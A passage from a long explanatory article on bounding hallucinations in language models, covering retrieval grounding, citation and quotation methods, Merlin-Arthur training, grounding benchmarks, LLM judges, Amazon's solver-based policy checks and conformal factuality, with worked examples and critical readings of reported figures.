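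The search uses few tokens but is slow. On Blocksworld, the 70-billion-parameter model generated an average of 589 tokens per problem, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini. Rule checking added 36 seconds on Blocksworld and 123 seconds on the artificial languages, which include the a, b, c strings. In the worst case, checking time grows exponentially. Someone also has to write the rules in a specialised logic language, although Albinhassan and colleagues point to work in which language models draft them.

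### Where exact meaning runs out

Code and puzzles are the strongest cases for bounded semantics because their languages have exact meanings, so nobody has to interpret an output before checking it. Software can also compute the rule, or a useful approximation, from the text so far, which lets the bound cover names and situations that nobody listed beforehand. The bound also prevents a model from using functions or variables it has invented, which is a form of confabulation.

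The bound does not guarantee that the program does its job. With the type check on every HumanEval program, 90.7% of Gemma 2 2B's programs compiled at the lowest temperature and 32.0% passed the tests. A stricter rule could narrow this gap, but only if someone can state exactly what the program should do. The rules of Sudoku fully define a correct solution, and for the rewriting task, ChopChop needed a correct program to start from. Most people who ask a model for code have neither a complete set of rules nor a correct program, and they make their request in ordinary English.

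Rules about meaning are even harder to enforce in prose, because readers don't agree on a formal meaning for it. Albinhassan and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing notion of validity does not suit tasks such as summarisation. Unlike a Blocksworld move, which is either legal or not, a summary can be slightly misleading.

Controlled natural languages are designed to close this gap by changing the language itself. They look like English but have a restricted grammar, and some have a fixed translation into logic. One of the best known is Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich have developed since the 1990s. They designed it so that every permitted sentence has exactly one reading.

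Take the clinic's timetable and the sentence "All the doctors are in on one day of the week." It could mean that each doctor has some day at work, which the table supports. It could also mean that there is a day when all four are in, which the table doesn't support, since no column has four marks. In Attempto, the order of the words settles the matter. "Every doctor works on a day" has only the first meaning, and anyone who wants the second has to write "There is a day that every doctor works on". A mask could keep the chatbot within this language, and a logic program could test each finished sentence against the table. (Translating unrestricted prose into logic after the fact is a different approach, which a later section covers.)

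A formal language gives sentences an exact structure, but somebody still has to define the words. For example, they have to decide whether "works" includes a doctor who is in the building but not seeing patients. Vague or hedged statements, such as "this treatment usually helps", are hard to put into a strict logical form without changing their meaning. A richer logic can express more, but entailment may then be undecidable.

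Readers can also misinterpret a controlled language, because its resemblance to ordinary English makes it easy to read but hides the conventions that make it exact. A patient who has never heard of Attempto will read its sentences as ordinary English and may choose a meaning that its designers excluded.

Finally, models learn mostly from unrestricted text, so a controlled language would often forbid the wording they are most likely to produce. The TOML experiment suggests that this can hurt performance even when the permitted wording means the same thing. Extra training may help. After Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B to write programs that the type checker accepts, its HumanEval score with the check on rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the trained model still scored higher, at 82.0%, with the check off.

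## Tying prose answers to source documents

Most of what organisations know is in contracts, manuals and reports, and nobody is going to rewrite it all in a controlled language. Developers usually leave these documents as they are and try to make the model answer from them, which researchers call grounded generation. The methods differ mainly in how much software enforces:

| Method | What the model receives | What software enforces | What still depends on the model |
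|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text in the prompt | The question and some passages | Nothing about the answer | Whether it uses the passages and reads them correctly |
| Answers with citations | The same, with a label on each passage | At most, that every cited passage exists | Whether the passage supports the sentence |
| Quotations only | The same, with positions in the text | Every word comes from the documents | Which words it selects and what it leaves out |
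| Facts inserted by reference | The question and the fields of a database | Every inserted value matches the database | Which field it picks and everything it writes around the value |

Quotation and insertion are hard to rank, because quotation restricts every word of the answer, while insertion restricts only the facts and lets the model write the sentences.

### Retrieval alone is not a bound

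Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual way to give a model access to documents. Software first splits the documents into passages. A small model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

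sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The few highest-scoring passages go into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from them. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), this replaces the task of knowing everything with the easier task of finding and using information.

Retrieval often helps a great deal, but nothing forces the answer to depend on the documents. The same is true when the supplied text is a formal ontology. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues pasted the Pizza Ontology into the prompts of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a method they describe as "hard-coding truth" into language models. The ontology is a teaching example with 100 classes and 800 logical statements about pizza. The models then answered 51 questions more accurately, but a model can still write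 that a Margherita has a meat topping even with the opposite statement in its prompt.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial products on questions that the supplied documents could not answer, where the correct response was to decline. In 54 such trials, CustomGPT.ai answered 9 times, OpenAI's retrieval product 12 times and Google's Gemini 53 times. Some of those answers may well have been true, but the documents supported none of them. When the documents did cover the question, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers out of 3,000 and Gemini gave 70 out of 3,000, or about 2% each, so a company that compared the two only on answerable questions would see hardly any difference.

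### Citations, quotations and inserted facts

In a system with citations, the model is told to follow each claim with the label of a source passage. Software can reject any label that matches no passage, which rules out invented citations, but this check doesn't show whether the passage supports the claim. In 2023 the Stanford researchers Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of four AI search engines. About three quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Those systems are long out of date, but any system that checks only labels can still cite a real passage that doesn't support the claim.

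Letitia Parcalabescu of the German company Aleph Alpha raises a different objection in *Bounding Hallucinations*, an article on the company's website: a model may pick its quotation after it has settled on an answer. The quotation can then be genuine even though the answer came from the model's memory. This objection concerns whether the answer depends on the passage, not whether the passage supports it. If the passage supports the answer, that is enough for a reader who only wants a supported claim. Dependence matters when documents change or differ from what is usual. A model that answers from memory may agree with the current contract and will go on giving the same answer after someone amends it.

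To rule out false quotations, a system can have the model output only positions in a document. If the model produces "212, 240", software copies the characters between those positions into the answer. Many reading-comprehension systems of the late 2010s worked this way. GopherCite, DeepMind's 2022 system, instead used a mask that let the model continue a quotation only with words from the source. Either method would have blocked the fake quotation in Deloitte's report.

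GopherCite still wrote its own answer next to the quotation. A stricter system prints only quotations, which makes it the narrowest form of Bouyamourn's evidential closure. Such a system can't compare two documents, do a calculation or answer "no" unless a document contains a sentence that already does so. It could also mislead by quoting only "this drug is safe in pregnancy" from the sentence "It is not true that this drug is safe in pregnancy". Requiring whole sentences prevents this, but the sentence before or after may still change the meaning.

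The last method in the table keeps the facts in a database and has the model refer to them. In SymGen, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere described in 2023, the model writes ordinary text but puts a field name wherever a value should go. At the clinic, it might write "Dr Lee is next in on [lee.next_day]", and software would replace the bracketed field name with the current entry. A reference to a field that does not exist causes an error instead of a guess. When the database changes, later answers use the new values.

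The model still chooses the words around the brackets. If it puts Dr Silva's field into a sentence about Dr Lee, the patient is told Dr Silva's day instead of Dr Lee's. In a company report, "Revenue fell to [revenue_2025]" would show the right figure even if revenue had risen, because no field controls the word "fell". The developer can have software choose between "rose" and "fell" too, but each such step turns more of the text into a fixed template. Someone must also extract the facts from the documents first, which most organisations hoped to avoid.

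### Training a model to notice missing evidence

Aleph Alpha's researchers try to change the model's behaviour instead of restricting its output. Their method adapts interactive proofs, an idea from the theory of computation in which a verifier called Arthur questions a more powerful prover called Merlin. Merlin should be able to convince Arthur of a true claim but not of a false one. Other researchers applied the idea to image classifiers in 2024. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Parcalabescu's article, extended it to retrieved documents.

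Arthur is the language model. Merlin and a third player, the adversary Morgana, are procedures that hide parts of a document from it. For each training question, the software hides one sentence of the document at a time and records how the probabilities of Arthur's possible answers change. Merlin then hides the sentences whose absence leaves the correct answer most likely, and Morgana hides those whose absence makes a wrong answer most likely. In the main experiments, each hides 60% of the document. They do this inside the model's attention mechanism, so there is no visible gap that Arthur could learn to recognise.

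Arthur trains on three versions of every document without being told which one he has. For the original and for Merlin's version, the target is the correct answer. For Morgana's, the targets are the correct answer and the word "Reject", with equal weight, since her cuts sometimes leave enough evidence behind. The quantity that training reduces is a weighted sum of three losses, which measure how far Arthur's output is from the target:

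L = 0.25 · L(original) + 0.5 · L(Merlin) + 0.25 · L(Morgana)

A model that always guesses does badly on Morgana's documents, and one that always declines does badly on the other two. The software makes new cuts for each batch using the current model. Nobody has to write or label unanswerable questions, which helps companies because their archives do not come with any.

The guarantee uses two error rates from a test set. The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the correct answer on Merlin's version. The soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana gets a wrong answer out of him. A theorem then gives a minimum for the precision Pr, which measures how reliably the sentences Merlin leaves visible indicate the correct answer:

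Pr ≥ 1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

A second formula converts precision into information, measured in bits:

I ≥ H(y) − H_b(Pr), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(y) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the document. Deiseroth and colleagues classify every output as correct or incorrect and assume that the two classes are equally common, which makes H(y) one bit. If both error rates are 10%, precision is at least 0.8 and H_b(0.8) is about 0.72, so the guaranteed information is 0.28 bits. Rare errors greatly reduce the guaranteed information because they are hard to predict.

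The full theorem multiplies ε_s by κ/α, and the short version above also assumes that κ and α both equal one. κ measures how unevenly the telltale features of a document are spread between the two classes. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that this imbalance is negligible for retrieved text, but they do not measure it. α compares Morgana's success at finding convincing cuts with Merlin's. If Morgana were only half as successful, α would be 0.5, and the guarantee in the example would drop from 0.28 to about 0.14 bits.

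The theorem suggests that a weak Morgana makes the result too optimistic, although Parcalabescu writes that it makes the result "only pessimistic". An adversary who overlooks the best way to fool Arthur makes him look more reliable than he is, and the error goes unnoticed if α is assumed to be one. A weak Merlin does make the result pessimistic. Parcalabescu also describes the score as applying to a single answer, but both error rates are averages over a test set. The guarantee therefore concerns the system's typical behaviour and doesn't establish whether a particular answer used the document.

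Deiseroth and colleagues trained three small models on three question sets, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and compared them with models trained in the ordinary way on the same data. The figures here are for Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three. Completeness and soundness are measured only on questions that the model could answer correctly when given the whole document.

| Question set | Training | Accuracy, whole document | Completeness | Soundness |
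|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | ordinary | 81% | 99% | 84% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Merlin-Arthur | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | ordinary | 84% | 99% | 24% |
| HotpotQA | Merlin-Arthur | 86% | 93% | 92% |
| TriviaQA | ordinary | 62% | 98% | 92% |
| TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 62% | 100% | 85% |

HotpotQA contains no unanswerable questions, so ordinary training never rewards the model for declining, and Morgana could draw a wrong answer from the model about three times in four. Merlin-Arthur training reduced this to about one time in twelve without reducing accuracy. On TriviaQA, however, soundness fell. In the paper, a correct answer counts as sound even if Morgana has removed the evidence and the model must have remembered the answer. Under the stricter definition in Parcalabescu's article, Arthur has to decline in that case.

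The paper also reports the information guarantee as a score from 0 to 1, but some of these scores don't match its own formula. On TriviaQA, the smallest Llama model has 99% completeness and 91% soundness after both ordinary and Merlin-Arthur training. The formula gives a score of about 0.55 in both cases, but the paper reports 0.03 for ordinary training and 0.29 for Merlin-Arthur training. The HotpotQA scores after Merlin-Arthur training, which range from 0.31 to 0.37, are much closer to what the formula gives. The percentages therefore seem a safer basis for judging the method than the scores.

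Parcalabescu reports a later test on real documents, in which the company took 100 legal questions from the approval files of a German hydrogen pipeline. Each question was whether the project met a certain legal condition, and in 22 cases the file did not contain enough information to answer. An internal model with 30 billion parameters identified 20 of those 22 as unanswerable from the file after Merlin-Arthur training, and 11 without it. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each identified 16, and the newer Claude Opus 5 only 6, although the prompt told every system to decline when the information was insufficient.

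Over all 100 questions, the specially trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15. Yet Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy of all the systems, so the specially trained model must have declined at least ten questions that the file did answer. The company ran the test itself, on one set of files with one attempt per question, and stronger models have come out since. The result is encouraging evidence that models can learn to notice when a file doesn't contain the answer, but it doesn't establish a bound, because the trained model can still output anything.

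### What grounding tests count as an error

Legal research was an early test of commercial retrieval because its vendors had large, well-kept collections and advertised their reliability. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal queries and read the answers by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Lexis+ AI, the best tool, answered 65% of queries accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. The other responses were incomplete answers or refusals.

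Those figures describe 2024 products, and the vendors have changed their models since. The study's definition of an error is still useful because it covers both whether an answer is true and whether its cited source supports it. A correct statement of the law that cites an irrelevant case counts as a hallucination, which is the right standard for a lawyer who has to cite that case in court.

General grounding benchmarks usually test only whether the source supports a response, regardless of whether the response is true. Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as for a summary or an explanation, that it must answer using only that document. A response fails if any informative claim in it lacks support. It also fails if it dodges the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell might reply that the company "faced challenges",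 which the document supports but which doesn't explain the fall.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reported scores for the second version of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it was newer and far better at recalling facts from memory. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. So the best models of that time failed on at least a quarter of the requests, even though they were given the source document.

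Some of those failures may be false alarms, because two language models grade the responses. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' grades with human ratings of 320 responses. The reported rates imply that people found 68 of the responses ungrounded. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 but also flagged 69 responses that people had accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly flagged 42. On that sample, the two models' scores would have averaged about 70%, compared with 79% from the human ratings.

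The retrieval company Vectara runs a leaderboard with a narrower task. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles, and a detector that Vectara also sells scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, but these lower a separate answer rate. The hallucination rate also does not measure whether a summary includes the main points, so a bland summary can do well.

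When Vectara introduced the current set of articles in late 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more difficult articles. The rates of larger models had changed little by May 2026. CodingFleet's blog post *AI model hallucination rates 2026* lists 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on that month's leaderboard. Newer models have since replaced both.

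Gemini 3 Pro therefore failed on 31% of requests in one test and 14% in the other. The two figures are compatible because FACTS asks for longer answers and also counts evasive ones as failures. Neither figure is comparable to the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which gives models no documents. All the tests that supplied documents gave the model the right one, but a retrieval system may not find it.

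### How a grounded answer goes wrong

A model can receive a correct and sufficient passage and still add a detail that isn't in it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that models often do this. *LUMINA*, a method for detecting such errors, is based on the view that they arise when a model gives its own knowledge too much weight relative to the supplied text. Other errors come from the sources or from how the system selects and combines them, so even a model that followed its documents perfectly would make them.

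Retrieval can miss the passage that matters. Parcalabescu gives the example of a buyer who discovers a defect in a delivery and notifies the supplier by signed letter 15 working days later. The contract allows ten working days, but the retriever misses that clause and returns one saying that notice must be in writing. The model checks the letter against only the returned clause and answers that the notice is in time. Vector search makes this kind of error likely because it ranks passages by subject, and both clauses are about notices of defects. A better retriever would miss fewer clauses, but the model would still get no signal when one was missing.

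A source passage may be false or out of date. Lawyers need to read old cases, so American case-law databases should and do still contain *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 decision that set the test for restrictions on abortion. But the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, so a research tool that presents the 1992 test as current law is wrong even if it quotes and cites the decision accurately. Storing each document's status with its text and filtering by it prevents this error, as long as someone keeps the status up to date.

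Sources can also contain statements that their authors never meant as fact. When someone asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and supported this with a genuine quotation of the advertising slogan.

A passage quoted accurately from a source may mean something different in its original context. One of the questions about the German pipeline asked whether the project could be exempted from certain nature-protection rules. The law required an application and either an overriding public interest that made the exemption necessary or an unreasonable hardship. The file did contain a sentence about the overriding public interest in hydrogen pipelines, but the developer had written it to support a different request. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 all concluded that the condition was met. Opus 4.8 and the model with Merlin-Arthur training said the file did not settle the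 question.

Splitting documents into passages makes this worse. The forum post *Pre ingestion an overlooked source of RAG hallucinations* describes a biology paper that gives three different values for the same quantity. The values apply to organisms of different sizes, but the paper explains this some distance from the numbers. A retriever may therefore return one value without the explanation, or two values that seem to contradict each other. Larger passages keep more context together, but they also bring in more irrelevant text, and fewer of them fit in the prompt.

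Finally, a model can join two true passages into a false claim. Suppose one page of the clinic's handbook says that Dr Lee takes blood samples, and the timetable shows that Dr Lee is in on Thursday. The chatbot tells a patient that Dr Lee can take a blood sample on Thursday and cites both. But Dr Lee takes samples only on Mondays, because that is the only day the laboratory collects them. Each half of the chatbot's claim has a source, so a check that looks up each half separately will pass it. Only a check of the whole claim against both passages would show that it doesn't follow from them. Quotation-only systems have a similar problem, because a reader who sees the two sentences side by side may draw the same conclusion.

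### Whether readers check the sources

A cited passage lets readers check an answer, whereas an answer from memory gives them nothing to look up. This explains why lawyers could use a tool that was wrong on a fifth of their questions. The advantage depends on readers actually checking the passage.

The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, users clicked on one of the summary's sources in only about 1% of visits. Most searches are probably about matters too minor to check, so professionals with more at stake may behave differently. But Deloitte's report left the firm before anyone noticed that some of its sources did not exist, even though invented sources are the easiest errors to find.

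Readers may even prefer the less reliable answers. In Liu, Zhang and Liang's study of AI search engines, systems with less accurate citations tended to get higher ratings for fluency and usefulness. One likely reason is that an answer that stays close to its sources reads like a string of extracts, while a freer one reads better and addresses the question more directly.

Systems can be designed to make their answers easier to check. SymGen links each inserted value to its cell in the database, and in a small user study by its developers, people verified text about 20% faster with these links. A citation to a single sentence is similarly quicker to check than one to a 40-page judgment. Even quick checks take time, though, and Parcalabescu points out that if one answer in ten is wrong and nothing marks which, a careful reader has to check all ten.

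Checking the cited passage exposes details that the model has added, and often passages that mean something else in their original setting. It does not reveal evidence that the answer leaves out. The buyer who looks up the clause in the supplier's contract will find that it is genuine and requires written notice, and that a signed letter satisfies it. To discover the ten-day limit, the buyer would have to read the rest of the contract.

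## Checking claims against rules or evidence after generation

Most readers don't check an answer's sources, but an operator can have software check them before anyone sees the answer. Few business systems do this. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan, 2026) distinguishes three places where rules can act. Input rules determine what a model receives, such as the definitions in its prompt and the tools it can use. Process rules interrupt its work, for example by requiring a manager's approval before a sensitive step. Output rules test what it has written. Tuan concludes that most existing systems constrain the input.

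Tuan's own platform is one of them. Its business agents receive excerpts from an ontology that covers job roles, industry terms, normal ranges for business figures, and regulations. To test whether this helps, Tuan gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, 50 tasks from five industries. The model did each task three times under each of four conditions, and a separate instance of the same model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.58 with no domain information, 0.77 with the ontology excerpts, and 0.80 with the excerpts plus a general quality check. The highest average was 0.83, with eight ordinary paragraphs about the industry.

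Tuan took the paragraphs from the same documents as the ontology, so they were tidier than typical search results. Their lead over the ontology was also not statistically significant on any measure. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that formal structure helps when the model only reads it. The information itself clearly helped, especially where the model knew least. The ontology raised scores by almost 0.3 in Vietnamese banking and insurance but by only about 0.12 in the three English-language industries. On one question about payment card security, which the model already answered perfectly, the ontology lowered the score to 0.42.

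As with the Pizza Ontology, the model can still contradict the information it was given. Tuan therefore proposes a validator for finished text, which the platform does not yet have. It would look up terms, much as the vocabulary checks described earlier look up identifiers, and test figures and statements against the ontology. Other researchers and companies have built output checks, most of which begin by splitting the answer into pieces.

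### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose the clinic's chatbot writes, "Dr Lee joined in 2019 and speaks Spanish. She is also in on Thursdays, which is handy." A language model can split this into three claims: Dr Lee joined in 2019, Dr Lee speaks Spanish, and Dr Lee is in on Thursdays. It has to replace "she" with a name so that software can test the third claim by itself, and leave out "which is handy" because no document could settle that. *DecMetrics* (2025) treats these as two separate steps after the split, one to restore context and one to filter out unverifiable statements.

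Splitting an answer can change what it claims. *TriQua* (2026) gives its splitting model a rule for reported opinions that turns "Critics described the movie as thrilling" into "Critics expressed a positive view". A review that called the film charming would support the new version but not the original.

Claims can also be too small or too large. Splitting them finely makes a check easy to inspect, but *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that it can strip away context. The earlier claim that Dr Lee can take a blood sample on Thursday would pass for this reason. *The Warrant Gap* therefore scores the evidence a second time against the whole original claim. In an analysis of misclassified claims, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker often accepted a large claim with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them.

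Deleting a failed claim takes less work than having the model repair it and loses less than withholding the whole answer, but it is not always safe. If the answer was "Dr Lee takes blood samples, but only on Mondays" and the checker finds no support for the second half, deleting that half leaves "Dr Lee takes blood samples", which could send patients on the wrong day.

### Judging whether the source supports a claim

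The most common test asks a language model, acting as a judge, whether the source entails the generated text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how often current judges get this wrong, using 2,675 responses to questions and requests with supplied sources. Human annotators had marked 943 of the responses as containing something that the source contradicted or did not support. The judges rated each response as a whole rather than claim by claim.

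One judge was gpt-6-sol, a general model from OpenAI. The others were decision models, which return only a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts. The table's last column is calculated from the reported error rates.

| Judge | Unsupported responses it missed | Supported responses it flagged | Unsupported share of the responses it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | about 4% |
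| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | about 12% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | about 15% |

All three have almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the shares they got right in each group), about 82.6%, but they would behave very differently in use. If gpt-6-sol decided which responses users saw, few bad ones would get through, but more than a third of the responses it blocked would be good. The pplx judge would block few good responses but let through about five times as many bad ones. Checking the whole set cost 9 cents with pplx and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol.

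The judges' stated confidence was too high, and it distinguished their correct decisions from their mistakes only moderately well. This limits how well an operator can use it to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

Some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check two older collections of news summaries. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewers could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. Even so, their first verdicts agreed with each other in only 88% and 83% of cases. If careful readers disagree this often about whether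 a summary is faithful, no judge can reach 100% on such labels.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) raises two further objections to relying on a single judge. One is volume, because a judge that catches 95% of unsupported answers still passes one in twenty of them. The other is that the judge is a language model too, so a plausible error that the writing model makes may also look plausible to the judge. A judge makes good answers more likely, but it doesn't enforce a bound in the strict sense, because its verdict is itself a prediction. (A later section covers theorems on whether software can detect hallucinations automatically.)

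### Proving a claim from written rules

If both the rules and the claim are in formal logic, a solver can check the claim by proof instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Amazon sells a service that does this, Automated Reasoning checks, for subjects such as refunds, mortgages and employee benefits. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

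First, a language model reads the company's policy and writes a list of variables and a set of logical rules. Staff can review the rules in structured English, test them and correct them. Later, when a chatbot has answered a question, language models translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C that use the same variables. By default the service makes three translations and needs all three to agree in meaning. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once, then compares P and C with the policy rules M:

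Valid: M ∧ P ⊨ C

Invalid: M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C

Satisfiable: neither holds

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", and ¬C means C is false. Four other verdicts cover premises that contradict the policy, translations that disagree, text that no variable represents, and text that is too long.

An and colleagues' example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. Visitors may pay up to half the price with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, sold in fives, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the chatbot is right:

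$37.50 × 0.60 + $10 = $32.50, plus 10% tax = $35.75

With credits, the price before tax rises to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. But 15 credits cost only $9, so the visitor pays $9 + $23.125 = $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is six cents under the budget. The solver finds this case and returns "Satisfiable", because the chatbot's "no" depends on whether the visitor uses credits. When An and colleagues asked two older Claude models to judge the same answer, both approved it, reasoning that credits could not help because of the smaller discount.

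The category "Satisfiable" can include invented claims, because a claim is consistent with the policy when the policy contains no information about it. Tuan's proposed logical test would accept such claims, since it accepts any statement that the ontology does not contradict. Amazon's service reserves "Valid" for claims that follow from the rules.

### What 99% accuracy measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. The number most likely refers to what An and colleagues call soundness:

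soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The benchmark has 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. Running each pair three times gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them about correct answers. The service made 10 wrong approvals, so its soundness was 99.4%, but it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The table compares the service with other checkers and, in the last row, with a hypothetical checker that rejects everything.

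| Checker | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations | 179 | 10 | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 344 | 27 | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Language-model judge, three runs that must agree | 396 | 30 | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| A checker that approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

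An and colleagues defend the measure by saying that their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They also report the low approval rate and argue that a rejected answer can be revised or sent to a member of staff. That is a fair defence for an operator, but a customer who has just received an approved answer cares about how often approvals are wrong. About one in 18 approvals is wrong for Amazon's checks, compared with about one in 14 for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. The solver's advantage is small by that standard, and Sonnet approved nearly four times as many correct answers.

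The benchmark may understate what the service can do, because nobody had corrected the automatically written rules. In a separate test on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. That test had only 62 cases, and the team had used some of them while correcting the rules.

Revision recovers some of the rejected answers. The service returns the reason for each verdict, such as the scenario with 15 credits, and a language model can use it to rewrite the answer. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of this raised the share of answers judged valid from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to be approved. The benchmark included 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents. After up to ten rounds, Amazon's checks had approved an answer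 to one of them, a panel of three judge runs had approved answers to nine, and the most lenient methods had approved answers to all 14.

### Errors the solver cannot detect

The solver works only on formulas, so its proof is only as reliable as the translation. Suppose the language model that formalises the park's policy turns "age greater than 65" into "age 65 or over". The solver will then prove that a visitor aged exactly 65 gets the discount. Translating the chatbot's answer three times doesn't catch this error, because all three translations are checked against the same faulty rule. The three translations can catch only errors made in translating the answer, and only if the three models don't make the same mistake.

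A translation can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may declare the statement valid. AWS warns that a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. The service only reports its verdicts, so for the check to act as a bound, the operator's own software has to withhold the answer.

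A solver can detect some errors in the rules because they make two rules conflict. Ryanair's policy says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions elsewhere. The automatic translation produced a general rule that omitted the exception for passengers who were denied boarding, and a separate rule that gave those passengers a refund. The solver reported the conflict, so the reviewers knew where to look. It would not flag a wrong rule that conflicts with no other rule.

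Research on other formal languages has run into the same two problems. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English into a logic for sequences of events, also compares several translations by meaning. Its evaluation excluded 48% of the examples in existing benchmarks because they were ambiguous or inconsistent, and identified missing vocabulary as the main obstacle to formalising driving law. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) translates computer programs for a proof checker but does not call the result end-to-end verification, because there is no formal proof that the translations are correct.

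The rules help little if a model only reads them. When An and colleagues replaced the original document with the rules in a judge's prompt, soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, but the share of correct answers approved fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. When the prompt contained both, soundness was slightly lower than with the document alone.

### Removing claims until an error rate holds

Many subjects have no written policy to translate into formal rules. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), does not need such rules. It uses a sample of checked answers to work out how much a system must delete from its output to keep errors below a chosen rate.

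The operator first collects n questions, has the model answer them, splits the answers into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. One way to score a claim is to have the model answer the question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain it. People then mark each claim as true or false. For every question, the operator finds the safe cut-off, which is the lowest score at which all the remaining claims are true. If α is the tolerated error rate, the system's threshold is the k-th smallest of these cut-offs, where

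k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below the threshold.

For example, nine calibration questions might have safe cut-offs of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.70. If a new answer has claims scoring 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.20, the system keeps the first two.

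The new question has a safe cut-off too, though nobody knows it. If the question comes from the same source as the other nine, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of the ten it is no higher than 0.70, and the answer then contains no false claim. Hence

Pr(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof does not require good scores or a good model. With a bad scoring method, false claims get high scores, so the threshold rises and the system deletes more. The proof does require a large enough sample, which for a 5% error rate means at least 19 questions. With only nine questions, k would be 10, but there would be only nine scores to choose from, so the system would have to delete everything.

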